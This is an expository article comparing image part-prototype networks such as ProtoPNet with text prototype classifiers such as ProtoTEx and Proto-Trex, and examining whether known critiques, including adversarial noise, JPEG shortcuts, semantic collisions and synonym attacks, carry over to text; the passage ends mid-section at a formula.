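# Do critiques of image part-prototype networks carry over to text prototype classifiers?

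## How prototype classifiers work on images and on text

A prototype classifier is a neural network that classifies an input by measuring how close it is to a small set of learned reference points, called prototypes. Each prototype represents something in the training data, such as the head of a woodpecker or a one-line complaint about slow service. To see why the network chose a class, a user can look at the training examples associated with the best-matching prototypes. This "this looks like that" explanation is appealing because the network uses the comparison to choose the class, whereas post hoc methods try to reconstruct a finished network's reasoning from outside and can get it wrong.

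*Language Model Meets Prototypes* (Wen, 2025) recounts how the prototype design began with images and how researchers later adapted it to text. Most of the criticism has focused on image networks. Researchers found that these networks measure similarity differently from how people judge it, that someone can manipulate the prototypes, and that the explanations help people less than the designers had claimed. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on the approach and counted 42 about images and two about text. This leaves open whether the criticisms apply to prototype classifiers in general or only to those that work on images.

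Image and text prototype classifiers share a pipeline. The encoder, also called the backbone, turns the input into one or more vectors (lists of numbers, often a few hundred long) in a latent space. It is usually a network already trained on a large general dataset. The prototype layer holds the prototypes, which are vectors in the same space, and computes the latent similarity between the input and each prototype, using either the distance between their vectors or the angle between them (cosine similarity). A linear layer then multiplies each similarity score by a weight, with one weight for every pair of prototype and class, and adds up the results for each class to give a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

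Finally, because people can't read a prototype vector, the interface shows a training example, or part of one, in its place. This displayed example plays a role in the prediction only if training has tied it to the prototype vector, and not every classifier is trained this way.

### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet and trained it to tell 200 bird species apart. ProtoPNet is a part-prototype network, which means it compares patches of an image with prototypes of patches. Its encoder is a convolutional network that starts from filters pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Part-prototype networks usually use a pretrained encoder, according to *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023). ProtoPNet's encoder turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each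 describing one patch. Each prototype is the same size as one of these vectors. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

The score of image $x$ against prototype $p_j$ is

$$s_j(x)=\max_{z\,\in\,\text{patches}(f(x))}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the encoder's output, $z$ runs over its 49 patch vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. The score is large when some patch is very close to the prototype, and it falls towards zero as the nearest patch moves away. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which is called max-pooling. In the paper's illustration, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Ignoring $\epsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances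 of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The linear layer has no bias term, so only the prototype scores enter the decision. Each prototype belongs to one species. Its weight starts at 1 for that species and at −0.5 for all the others, and the final stage of training shrinks the negative weights towards zero, because "not a cardinal, therefore a jay" makes a poor explanation. (Elhadri and colleagues describe ProtoPNet's weights as always positive. Some later networks do work that way, but the original only leans in that direction.)

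Training has three stages. The encoder and the prototypes first learn together, from the classification error plus two extra terms. One extra term pulls at least one patch of every training image towards a prototype of the right species, and the other pushes patches away from the prototypes of wrong species. Then comes projection, which replaces each prototype with the encoding of its nearest training patch:

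$$p_j\ \leftarrow\ \arg\min_{z\,\in\,\mathcal{Z}_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2$$

The set $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains every patch vector from training images of the prototype's class. The last stage adjusts the linear layer to the moved prototypes.

The interface can justifiably show a photograph for each prototype because projection makes the prototype the encoding of a real image patch. This removes the need for a decoder, a second network that generates a picture from a vector. An earlier prototype network relied on one, and Chen and colleagues report that it failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) call projection crucial to the claim that ProtoPNet is interpretable, and that seems right.

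Moving the prototypes can change predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how much the logits change. Their conditions require, roughly, that no prototype moves far compared with its distance to the input. Then the logit of the correct class falls by at most $m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much movement the conditions allow. The logits of the wrong classes rise by no more than the same amount, so a correct prediction stays correct if the top two logits are at least twice the bound apart. The guarantee is loose, since with ten prototypes per class it requires a gap of nearly 14 even when $\delta$ is close to zero and the prototypes hardly move. For comparison, the best head match in the paper's woodpecker example scores 6.499.

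### ProtoTEx

A text prototype classifier classifies an input by its similarity to prototypes of documents, sentences or spans. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) built one to decide whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. The dataset has 21,230 sentences, 35.2% of which contain propaganda. The encoder is BART-large, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. It produces one representation for the whole sentence, so there is no grid to max-pool over.

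The model has 20 prototypes, 19 for propaganda and one for its absence, on the reasoning that the only distinctive feature ordinary sentences share is that they lack the features of propaganda. The prototype layer outputs the squared distance $d_j=\lVert x-p_j\rVert_2^2$ from the encoded sentence $x$ to each prototype, and the linear layer, again without a bias, computes the logit of class $k$ as $\sum_j W_{kj}\,d_j$. Because $d_j$ is a distance, a negative weight means that being closer to the prototype raises the logit of the class. ProtoPNet uses similarities instead, so a positive weight has this effect there.

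Two losses hold the prototypes and the training examples together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{p1}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\lVert p_j-x_i\rVert_2^2\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{p2}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j\lVert x_i-p_j\rVert_2^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ draws each of the $m$ prototypes towards its nearest training sentence, and $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$ draws each of the $n$ training sentences towards its nearest prototype. Training alternates between two loops. One updates only the prototypes, using $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$. The other keeps the prototypes fixed and updates the encoder and the linear layer, using the classification error and $\mathcal{L}_{p2}$. The encoder therefore rearranges the whole latent space around the prototypes as training goes on.

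Without normalised distances, this procedure places the prototypes too close together. Das and colleagues listed the five training sentences nearest to each prototype and found only 17 different sentences among the 100 entries. After they normalised the distances, there were 88. The finished model reached a macro-F1 of 0.75 (an average over both classes of a score that combines precision and recall), the same as BART-large without prototypes.

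Das and colleagues do not project prototypes onto training examples. Instead, they show the user the closest training sentence for each of the prototypes that weighed most in a decision. They call these explanations faithful by design, meaning that the explanations accurately reflect what the model computed. This is true of the prototype vectors, since the decision passes through nothing else after the encoder. It doesn't follow for the displayed sentences, because $\mathcal{L}_{p1}$ makes the distance between a prototype and its displayed example small but doesn't eliminate it.

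### The arithmetic in two dimensions

An invented example makes that gap concrete. Take a sentiment classifier whose latent space has only two dimensions, with a negative prototype at $p_1=(1,0)$ and a positive one at $p_2=(0,1)$. Somebody enters a review, and the encoder places it at $x=(0.2,\,0.9)$. The squared distances are

$$d_1=(0.2-1)^2+(0.9-0)^2=1.45\qquad\qquad d_2=(0.2-0)^2+(0.9-1)^2=0.05$$

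If each prototype has a weight of −1 to its own class and 0 to the other, as in a simplified ProtoTEx without the normalisation, the logits are −1.45 for negative and −0.05 for positive. The softmax then gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$, about 0.80.

Suppose the training sentence nearest to $p_2$ is "Great food, kind staff", with encoding $(0.3,\,0.6)$. Without projection, the user reads that sentence as the reason for the verdict, but the model measured the distance from the review to $p_2$, where no sentence lies. That squared distance is 0.05, while the squared distance from the review to the displayed sentence is 0.10. Projection would move $p_2$ onto the sentence, so the model would measure the distance to the sentence the user sees. The probability would drop slightly, to 0.79. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, both the mismatch in distance and the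 change in probability could be larger.

The choice of similarity function also affects the prediction. For the same review and prototypes, ProtoPNet's formula turns the original two distances into scores of about 0.52 and 3.04, and with weights of 1 and 0 the positive class gets a probability of 0.93. The logarithm in the formula raises the score of a near-exact match far more than the plain distance does.

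### Where text models part from image models

ProtoPNet compares image patches, while most text models compare whole sentences or longer passages. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) presents ProSeNet, which compresses an entire review into one vector with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence word by word. It scores similarity as $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is again the squared distance, and allows no negative weights. (On the invented review, with weights of 1 and 0, that gives 0.67.) In an example that shows the method at its best, the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" has a similarity of 0.69 to "good food but worst service", which carries a weight of 2.1 for the negative class, and 0.30 to "service is really slow", which carries a weight of 1.1. Together, these two prototypes add 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1, or about 1.78, to the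 score for the negative class.

Those reviews all had fewer than 25 words. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020), in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, object that a reader cannot see why a ten-sentence review that praises the food and complains about the waiter should resemble some other long, mixed review. Their ProtoryNet matches each sentence of a document to its nearest prototype, then passes the sequence of matches through an LSTM. On Yelp reviews, ProSeNet was more accurate than ProtoryNet for short texts (94.3% against 86.3% for a ProtoryNet with a frozen encoder) and less accurate for long ones (93.1% against 94.9%). However, the LSTM makes ProtoryNet less transparent, because the decision is no longer a weighted sum that a reader could check by hand.

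Images and text also differ as inputs. Pixel values vary continuously, so a pixel can change by an amount no eye detects, while text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can only be replaced by other tokens. This also makes text prototypes harder to turn back into readable text. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) points out that a vector from a continuous space has no direct translation into categorical text. Das and colleagues tried adding a reconstruction loss, taken from the decoder approach, but dropped it because training became unstable.

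Image and text encoders also differ in what they have learned before training on the task. An ImageNet backbone has learned to sort photographs into labelled categories, while a language encoder has learned from broad text. The sentences it represents as similar may not be similar in ways that matter for, say, detecting propaganda. Text models differ in how much they retrain the encoder. Das and colleagues update BART throughout, whereas Friedrich and colleagues optimise only the prototypes and the final layer in Proto-Trex. Hong and colleagues tried both approaches and found that fine-tuning raised accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 87.1% to 91.4%. Unlike these models, ProSeNet uses an LSTM that learns from the task's own data.

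Some text models project their prototypes, while others only show the nearest example. Friedrich and colleagues found that projection can substantially reduce accuracy on text. With the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, projection reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 87.2% on Yelp reviews and from 80.7% to 67.8% on toxic comments. They found projection unsuitable for prototypes made of a few words, because a word's vector depends so heavily on its context. In that version, the nearest neighbour shown to the reader only approximates the prototype.

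| Model | Unit compared | Encoder | Prototypes | What the displayed example is | From scores to class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (Chen and colleagues) | Image patch | Convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, then updated | 10 per class | Projected patch | Linear |
| ProSeNet (Ming and Qu) | Whole short review | LSTM trained on the task | 100 to 200 at the start | Projected review, optionally trimmed to its key words | Linear, no negative weights |
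| ProtoryNet (Hong and colleagues) | Each sentence of a document | Pretrained sentence encoder, frozen or updated | 200, pruned to between 7 and 23 | Projected sentence | LSTM and further layers |
| Proto-Trex (Friedrich and colleagues) | Whole text, or groups of words | Pretrained language model, not updated | 10 | Projected text; nearest neighbour only for groups of words | Linear |
| ProtoTEx (Das and colleagues) | Sentence | BART-large, updated | 20 | Nearest training sentence, no projection | Linear |

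Two designs newer than these four text models, Wei and Zhu (2025) and *ProtoSiTex* (2025), match prototypes to pieces of a sentence, which is closer to how ProtoPNet matches prototypes to image patches. Other new designs build prototypes into language models that generate text. In *Prototype Transformer* (2026), one prototype responds to negative contractions such as "don't" and "can't". In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), each prototype supports particular next words in a fixed pattern, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a short label for it. This label is a less direct guide to the prototype's vector than a training sentence is.

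### The image critiques and the test for carrying over

Elhadri and colleagues sort the open problems of part-prototype models under four headings. The largest concerns the prototypes. There are too many, they repeat each other, and some depict background or nothing a person could name. A match does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it, patches that people find different get high similarity scores, and the highlighted region may not be the one that drove the score. Under methodology they list thin theory, unstable multi-stage training, prototypes that change from one training run to the next, and the lack of any agreed way to evaluate explanations. Generalization covers the narrow range of tasks, mostly fine-grained image recognition, and the inability to count prototypes or relate them to one another. Safety and use covers biased data, shortcuts, adversarial attacks, harmful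 user feedback, and explanations that do not always help people understand a prediction. Many of these problems relate to an assumption that Hoffmann and colleagues stated explicitly, that the network rates two patches as similar if and only if people do. They showed that it fails in one direction with faint noise and in the other with JPEG compression.

These findings don't apply to text just because the architectures share a name, and the survey treats the meaning of a prototype in text as unsettled. A critique *carries over* if its cause is present in text models, and it is *confirmed* only if somebody has shown the failure on text. Deciding whether a critique carries over means tracing the image failure to the part of the pipeline that causes it and checking whether text models have that part. All five models in the table use distance in a learned latent space, so a critique that rests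 on this distance carries over even if nobody has tested it on text. ProtoPNet also stretches a 7 by 7 grid over the photograph to decide which pixels to highlight. ProtoTEx shows whole sentences and has no such step, so a critique of the stretching does not apply to it. Text models can also fail in ways that no image network could, and finding those failures requires a separate search.

The gap between a prototype and its displayed example can vary between text models, or within one model over time. In ProtoTEx, the gap is permanent. ProSeNet closes it at each projection, every four passes through the training data, but it reopens when further training changes the encoder.

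## Small changes to the input

Hoffmann and colleagues require ProtoPNet's similarity scores to match human judgement because the user sees two patches side by side and has to work out why the network matched them. If the network used something other than the similarity a person would see, the user could find it only by reading the encoder's vectors, which nobody can do.

Their two experiments make changes to a photograph that people barely notice. The first makes unlike patches score as similar, and the second makes like patches score as different. (Mismatches also turn up in unedited inputs, and an attacker can alter the model instead of the input, as *Birds look like cars* (2025) does through the projection step. Those are separate problems.)

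### The head on the stomach

The noise experiment starts with a photograph that ProtoPNet classifies correctly and a prototype that it matches in a sensible place, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. The aim is to move the match somewhere absurd. Let $S$ be the grid cells where the prototype $p$ matches best and $S'$ the cells where the attacker wants it to match. The attack looks for noise $\delta$ that maximises

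$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{k\in S'} s(z_k,p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} s(z_k,p)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \frac{8}{255}$$

Here $z_k$ is the encoder's vector for cell $k$ of the noisy photograph and $s$ is the similarity score. The limit keeps each colour value within 8 steps of the original on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 3%. The search method, projected gradient descent, computes which direction to change each pixel, changes it by up to 2 steps, trims anything over the limit, and repeats this 40 times.

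After this change, ProtoPNet still named the right species, but it matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received before. Hoffmann and colleagues then attacked the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. The best match moved for at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with a ResNet-34 encoder. This criterion is lenient, since a move to any other patch counts, even a plausible one, but the rates are so high that this hardly matters.

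A small change to the input can alter the explanation, which depends on where a prototype matches best, without changing the label. Max-pooling discards the location of the best match, so the linear layer receives the same number whether a head prototype scores 4 on the stomach or on the head.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) had already used such noise against an interpretability mechanism, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as new. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, they attacked PrototypeDL, an older prototype network that relied on a decoder. They used images of digits and much stronger noise (up to 0.3 per pixel, compared with 8/255, or about 0.03). In one case, the nearest prototype to an image of a 2 was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified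 the image as a 2. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, because the linear layer's weights are constant and nothing in training had forced the encoder to treat nearly identical images alike. Text prototype classifiers also have an encoder followed by a linear layer, so there is reason to expect similar problems in them.

### Half the birds compressed

For the opposite direction, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved all their photographs as JPEGs at 20% quality, which leaves traces that people hardly see. They trained ProtoPNet on the mixture, then took a test photograph from a compressed species, noted the best-matching prototype, and fed in the same photograph without the compression. The prototype's similarity score dropped sharply. The ranking of prototypes also changed, so a user would have seen different prototypes for what looks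 like the same picture. The paper shows these drops on individual photographs and doesn't average them over the test set.

With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% when the test photographs were compressed as in training and 44.8% when none were compressed. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the compressed species, which made up roughly half the images. Accuracy on those species must have fallen by about 70 percentage points. The 80.2% is also higher than the 75.8% that the same design reached on ordinary photographs. The network had apparently learned to use the compression traces as a clue to the species, since they rule out half the candidates. Nothing in the explanation reveals this, so a user who sees a highlighted wing next to another wing assumes that the wings matched.

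Each problem has a partial remedy. Adversarial training, which adds attack noise to the training images and keeps the correct labels, cut the success rate of the stomach attack from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. The remedy for the JPEG problem reduces accuracy far less. When the researchers compressed each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species, the similarity scores became much steadier, though not perfectly steady, and accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76.3%. But this remedy only works if people already know which trace to worry about.

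Hoffmann and colleagues call their paper a plea for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They tested one architecture on one dataset of bird images. They concede that the noise result is "not overly surprising" and think the JPEG result matters more in practice, since real training data often come from several sources. They suspect that the noise in MRI and ultrasound scans has similar effects, which would be worse because few people can recognize a nonsensical match between two scans, while most can tell a bird's head from its stomach.

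### What changes when the input is words

Text has no real equivalent of imperceptible noise, because tokens can only be swapped for other tokens. The model turns each token into a vector that could shift by tiny amounts, but an attacker types words, and most vectors near the one for "good" don't belong to any word. The closest equivalent is a character that looks identical on screen, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin one, and software can convert those back before the encoder receives them.

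Since the edits are visible, attacks on text must instead preserve the meaning of the original. This is much harder to check than a limit on pixel values. Researchers often use a second encoder to score how similar the two texts are, which is awkward when the question is whether an encoder's similarity scores can be trusted.

Failed explanations are also harder to identify for text than for images. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) notes that researchers can choose image perturbations that barely affect a classifier's output, whereas a small edit to a text can affect it severely. A classifier can also give two wordings the same label for different reasons, in which case a faithful explanation should change. Replacing "professor" with "poet" may therefore be a good reason for the displayed example to change, whereas a head prototype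 that matches a bird's stomach is plainly wrong.

Damaging edits are also harder to search for in text. There are more than $10^{89}$ possible texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, and an attacker can't move gradually from one to the next. Practical attacks take shortcuts, typically ranking the words by influence and trying a few replacements for each. These attacks can fail even when a damaging edit exists, so text models can look more robust than they are.

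### Unrelated texts that score as similar

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) looks for "semantic collisions", texts that are unrelated to a given text but that a language model scores as similar to it. The method starts with blends of words, in which each position holds a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Unlike words, blends vary continuously, so gradients can improve them. A search then replaces the blends with actual words from left to right, keeping the combinations that score best. The two steps repeat until the score stops rising.

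For the question "Does cannabis oil cure cancer? Or are the sellers hoaxing?" the method produced "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince". The model was at least 99% confident that this was a paraphrase. The two texts are partly related, because the filter meant to exclude related words missed "Seller" and "marijuana". But the collisions were generally very dissimilar to their targets. On one of the paraphrase datasets, they averaged −0.22 on an independent similarity measure that runs from −1 to 1, compared with 0.66 for real paraphrases.

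Most of the models in that paper process both texts together, which a prototype classifier doesn't do. The most similar system suggests replies in a conversation. It encodes the conversation and each candidate reply separately and compares the two vectors, much as a prototype layer compares an input with a prototype. In this system, nonsense collisions ranked first 99.8% of the time. Song and colleagues also made collisions that a language model scores as plausible, and these ranked first 86.0% of the time. One of them begins "then not have been an animal, or a human or a soldier", in reply to somebody who had trained as a vet and disliked it. A person would notice that the reply was odd, but an automatic filter might not. A filter strict enough to remove 90% of the plausible collisions in that task would also have removed 93.8% of the genuine replies.

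The noise direction of the image critique has a counterpart in text encoders, although nobody seems to have shown it on a text prototype classifier. The attack needs full access to the model, and the collisions transfer poorly to other models. In the paraphrase task, 64.5% of the nonsense collisions also fooled a copy of the same model trained from a different random start, but none fooled a model built on a different pretrained encoder.

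An attacker could easily get most of that access to some text prototype classifiers. Proto-Trex leaves its pretrained encoder unchanged, so anyone who knows which encoder it uses can download it. Where Proto-Trex projects its prototypes, an attacker could also encode the example shown in an explanation to get the prototype's vector, and use that vector as a target. An attacker would get much less access to an image network that retrains its encoder, as ProtoPNet does.

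### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

There is direct evidence from text prototype classifiers on the opposite case, where texts with the same meaning get different scores. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) tested in *Robust Text Classification* whether prototypes make text classifiers harder to fool. Their model resembles ProtoTEx. It uses the same kinds of losses to pull prototypes and training texts together, plus another loss that pushes prototypes apart, and it doesn't project prototypes onto training texts. They built it on three encoders (BART, BERT and ELECTRA), retraining only the last layer of each, and compared it with the same encoders without prototypes. The three main datasets were IMDB film reviews (two classes), AG News articles (four) and DBPedia encyclopedia entries (nine).

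They used five published attacks. DeepWordBug changes characters, while PWWS and TextFooler swap words for synonyms. BAE hides a word and lets a language model propose a replacement, and TextBugger mixes typos with word swaps. An attack succeeds when it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. These are the success rates of TextFooler, one of the two most effective attacks, against BERT:

| Dataset | Without prototypes | With prototypes, best settings | With prototypes, average over settings |
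|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.9% | 79.8% | 92.4% |
| AG News | 88.8% | 70.5% | 82.1% |
| DBPedia | 61.3% | 41.0% | 51.3% |

With the best settings, prototypes lowered the attack success rate in all 45 combinations of attack, dataset and encoder. In some cases, attacks also had to change more of the text. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 5.0% of the words in the plain model's reviews and 15.4% in the prototype model's. But the "best settings" column favors the prototypes, because Sourati and colleagues tried two distance functions, five numbers of prototypes and three values for each of three loss weights, 270 combinations in all, and picked the ones that turned out most robust. The plain models had no comparable range of settings to choose from. The average column is a better estimate of what someone would get without tuning against the attacks, and it shows a much smaller benefit.

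The prototype models' advantage shrinks further when attack texts made against other models are reused. The prototype models beat the plain ones in 93.7% of these comparisons with the best settings, but in only 31.2% when averaged over settings. Plain models given adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data, beat even the best prototype models in 71.2% of cases.

Having only two prototypes or a strong clustering loss did the most to make models easy to fool. Clustering loss pulls every training text towards its nearest prototype. Its effect here is a concern because clustering is meant to make a prototype stand for a recognisable group of texts.

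After the encoder, the prediction depends only on the distances to the prototypes, so an edit that flips the label must have changed those distances. If the edit also preserved the meaning, it violated the requirement that similarity to the network should match similarity to a person. These attacks would then confirm the critique on text, in the same direction that JPEG compression tested on images. The weak point is the assumption that the edits preserve meaning. Sourati and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.97 between original and edited texts, but that figure comes from another encoder, and some of their examples clearly change the meaning.

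One of those is a DBPedia entry about Saint Eigrad, a saint of sixth-century Wales. TextFooler changed one occurrence of "saint" to "street". The two most important prototypes were then ones associated with places instead of people, and the model classified the entry as a place. Sourati and colleagues present this as a case where prototypes help explain an error, and the prototypes do help here. But an entry that calls its subject a street arguably does resemble entries about places, so the error isn't good evidence that the model's measure of similarity differs from a person's.

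Ordinary rewording did much less damage. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the test texts, the accuracy of the BERT prototype model fell from 92.8% to 91.2% on AG News and from 95.2% to 95.0% on IMDB. The large failures come from searching for harmful edits, as they did with the birds and the noise. But accuracy doesn't measure whether the paraphrases changed which examples the user would see.

*ProtoTTA* (Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure that with random typos. It tested ProtoLens, Wei and Zhu's model that matches prototypes to pieces of a sentence, by training it on Yelp reviews and evaluating it on Amazon reviews with added typos. With simulated keyboard slips, accuracy was 89.4% at the mildest level and 71.5% at the most severe. The similarity between the prototype scores of clean and corrupted reviews was only 17.9 out of 100, compared with 88.2 for an image network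 on corrupted bird photographs.

That would be a striking result, but the numbers reported with it are inconsistent. Abootorabi and colleagues report that ProtoLens gave the same prediction for the clean and corrupted versions of a review only 50.7% of the time, and that its average accuracy on corrupted reviews was 80.8%. If its accuracy on clean reviews was about 90%, it must have classified both versions correctly, and therefore identically, at least 71% of the time. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 17.9 figure is little more than a reason to repeat the measurement.

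*Prototype Transformer* provides indirect evidence from a language model that has prototypes inside it. The paper measures how far the model's next-word predictions move after a small edit to a sentence, such as a synonym or a typo, then measures again with the prototypes forced to respond as they did to the original sentence. If the edit acted through the prototypes, this should undo most of the change, but it removed about 4% of it for synonyms and 11% for typos. Most of the effect of an edit therefore bypasses the prototypes in that model. A prototype classifier has no such bypass, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a concern for newer designs that build prototypes into text generators.

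### Moving the explanation while the label stays

The attacks that Sourati and colleagues ran aim to flip the label. The stomach attack left the correct label in place and changed the explanation for it. This is arguably worse for an explanation method, because someone might notice a flipped label but would have no reason to check the explanation behind a correct one.

Text prototype classifiers could have a similar problem. A whole-sentence model has no grid, so a match can't move from head to stomach, but a small change to the input can change which prototype matches best. Suppose the invented sentiment classifier from the previous section, with its negative prototype at $(1,0)$ and its positive one at $(0,1)$, has a second positive prototype at $(0.6,\,1.2)$. The review at $(0.2,\,0.9)$ has squared distances of 0.05 and 0.25 to the two positive prototypes, so the user sees the example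 for the first. If replacing a word with a synonym moves the review to $(0.4,\,1.0)$, the squared distances become 0.16 and 0.08, and the user sees the other example. With the same weights as before, the probability of the positive class only changes from 0.76 to 0.75. ProtoTEx has 19 prototypes for propaganda, so many such switches between prototypes are possible.

Sourati and colleagues report one case, apparently by accident, in which a small change to the input changed an important prototype but not the prediction. DBPedia's entry on Inta Ezergailis describes her as a professor emerita at Cornell, and TextFooler changed this to "poet and scholar". The model still classified the entry correctly as a person, but one of its two most important prototypes changed from one associated with people to one associated with creative works. The paper says that the prototypes stayed the same in this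 example, but its own table shows the change. This is only one case, and the shift seems reasonable because the altered text describes a poet.

A proper test would take texts that a prototype classifier gets right and search for edits that change the displayed example but keep both the label and the meaning, then count how often the search succeeds. People would have to judge whether the edited text still means the same and whether the new example still fits. Random synonym swaps would serve as a comparison, to show how often the example changes without a deliberate attack. No published study appears to have done this on a text prototype classifier.

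The nearest experiment concerns a different type of explanation, scores for how much each word contributed to a prediction. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) attacked methods that produce these scores. Their algorithm finds the words whose removal changes the scores most, tries up to 15 synonyms for each, rejects any that change the predicted label, and keeps the one that changes the scores most. In a short review of a horror film, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" kept the label the same but reduced the correlation between the old and new word scores to 0.18. The attack was more effective than random synonym swaps on all five datasets and all the models they tried. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found that paraphrasing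 not designed as an attack can also change BERT's word scores without changing the label, though the overall effect was slight.

Some of the attack's "synonyms" are dubious. In one news item, it replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes who the story is about. But the algorithm would suit prototypes well, because it needs only the model's outputs and explanations. A researcher could replace the word scores with the list of prototype similarities and leave the rest unchanged. Nobody has run this experiment, though it wouldn't be hard to set up.

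At least one of the original critics expects the problem to carry over. Claudio Fanconi, second author of the 2021 bird paper, later built the text prototype classifier described in *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023). The classifier encodes a sentence with a pretrained language model and learns which dimensions of the vector matter for the task, so the similarity score can ignore the rest. It projects its prototypes and then keeps them fixed for the last three passes through the data. Even so, *This Reads Like That* lists the model's reliance on a black-box encoder as a limitation, and cites the bird experiments as evidence that manipulated inputs can produce explanations that make no sense to people. Fanconi and colleagues didn't test this on their own model. Ignoring irrelevant dimensions might make the model more stable under irrelevant edits, or might only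 leave an attacker fewer dimensions to target.

### Boilerplate as the text version of JPEG traces

JPEG traces mattered because they indicated where a photograph came from rather than what it showed. Text contains many similar traces, such as news agency credits, standard disclaimers, email signatures and leftover web code. If most of the training texts for one class come from one source, a classifier can learn to recognize the source instead of the subject. Its prototypes would then match texts that share a credit line, while the user assumes they share a topic.

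AG News, one of the most common test sets for text prototype classifiers, may contain incidental text that affects explanations. Ivankay and colleagues counted the words their attack replaced most often in this dataset. The news agency names "reuters" and "ap" (Associated Press) ranked first and fourth, with about 146,000 replacements for "reuters", and changing them helped alter the explanations. This is only suggestive, because common words will rank high on such a list anyway ("said" and "new" came second and third). One of the articles they reproduce also contains a stray "quot;", a fragment of web code unrelated to the news.

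The bird experiment would be easy to repeat on such data. A researcher could add an agency credit to every training article in half the classes, train a prototype classifier, remove the credits from the test articles, and measure how far the similarity scores and accuracy fall. Nobody seems to have tried it. The cause is present in text, since the encoder reads the credit with the rest of the article. This part of the critique therefore carries over but remains unconfirmed.

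Readers can see "(Reuters)" at the start of both the input and the displayed example, whereas a JPEG trace is nearly invisible. They may still not suspect it, because a model that displays whole sentences doesn't indicate which words produced the match. Developers can also fix the problem more easily than they could with images. They can search the training data for repeated phrases and delete them, or add credits at random to articles of every class, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with compression.

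## What the encoder treats as similar

Most of the failures so far required someone to alter a text or a photograph. But an explanation can also mislead when both texts are ordinary and unaltered, because latent similarity can differ from the similarity a reader would notice.

An encoder's measure of similarity can differ from a reader's because of how the encoder is trained. BERT, for example, learns to predict hidden words, and it can do that well without placing two texts close together whenever a reader would call them alike. Fine-tuning then trains the encoder to separate a task's classes, which is also different from matching a reader's judgment. Image backbones have the same problem, since they can sort photographs into ImageNet's categories without placing images that look alike close together. The critique of image networks therefore carries over to text models, because its cause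 is present in both.

Sentence encoders are a partial exception, because their developers train them further to place similar texts close together, but what counts as similar depends on the training pairs. According to *Representation biases in sentence transformers* (2023), the original Sentence-BERT treated two sentences as similar if one followed from the other. Later encoders learned from more than a billion pairs, including duplicate questions and Reddit conversations. A reader wouldn't necessarily call a Reddit comment and its reply similar.

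It is also less clear which texts a reader would judge similar than which birds. Someone sorting reviews by topic would group a delighted review of a pizzeria with a furious one of the same place, while someone sorting by sentiment would treat them as opposites.

### Frozen encoders

Some text prototype classifiers, including Proto-Trex, leave the pretrained encoder unchanged, or frozen. Its vectors have to serve many tasks, so they reflect topic, style, length and sentiment all at once, and the similarity score mixes these together. Fanconi and colleagues deal with this by learning a weight for each dimension of the vectors:

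$$S_w(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle_w}{\sqrt{\langle u,u\rangle_w\;\langle v,v\rangle_w}}\qquad\text{with}\quad \langle a,b\rangle_w=\sum_k w_k\,a_k\,b_k$$

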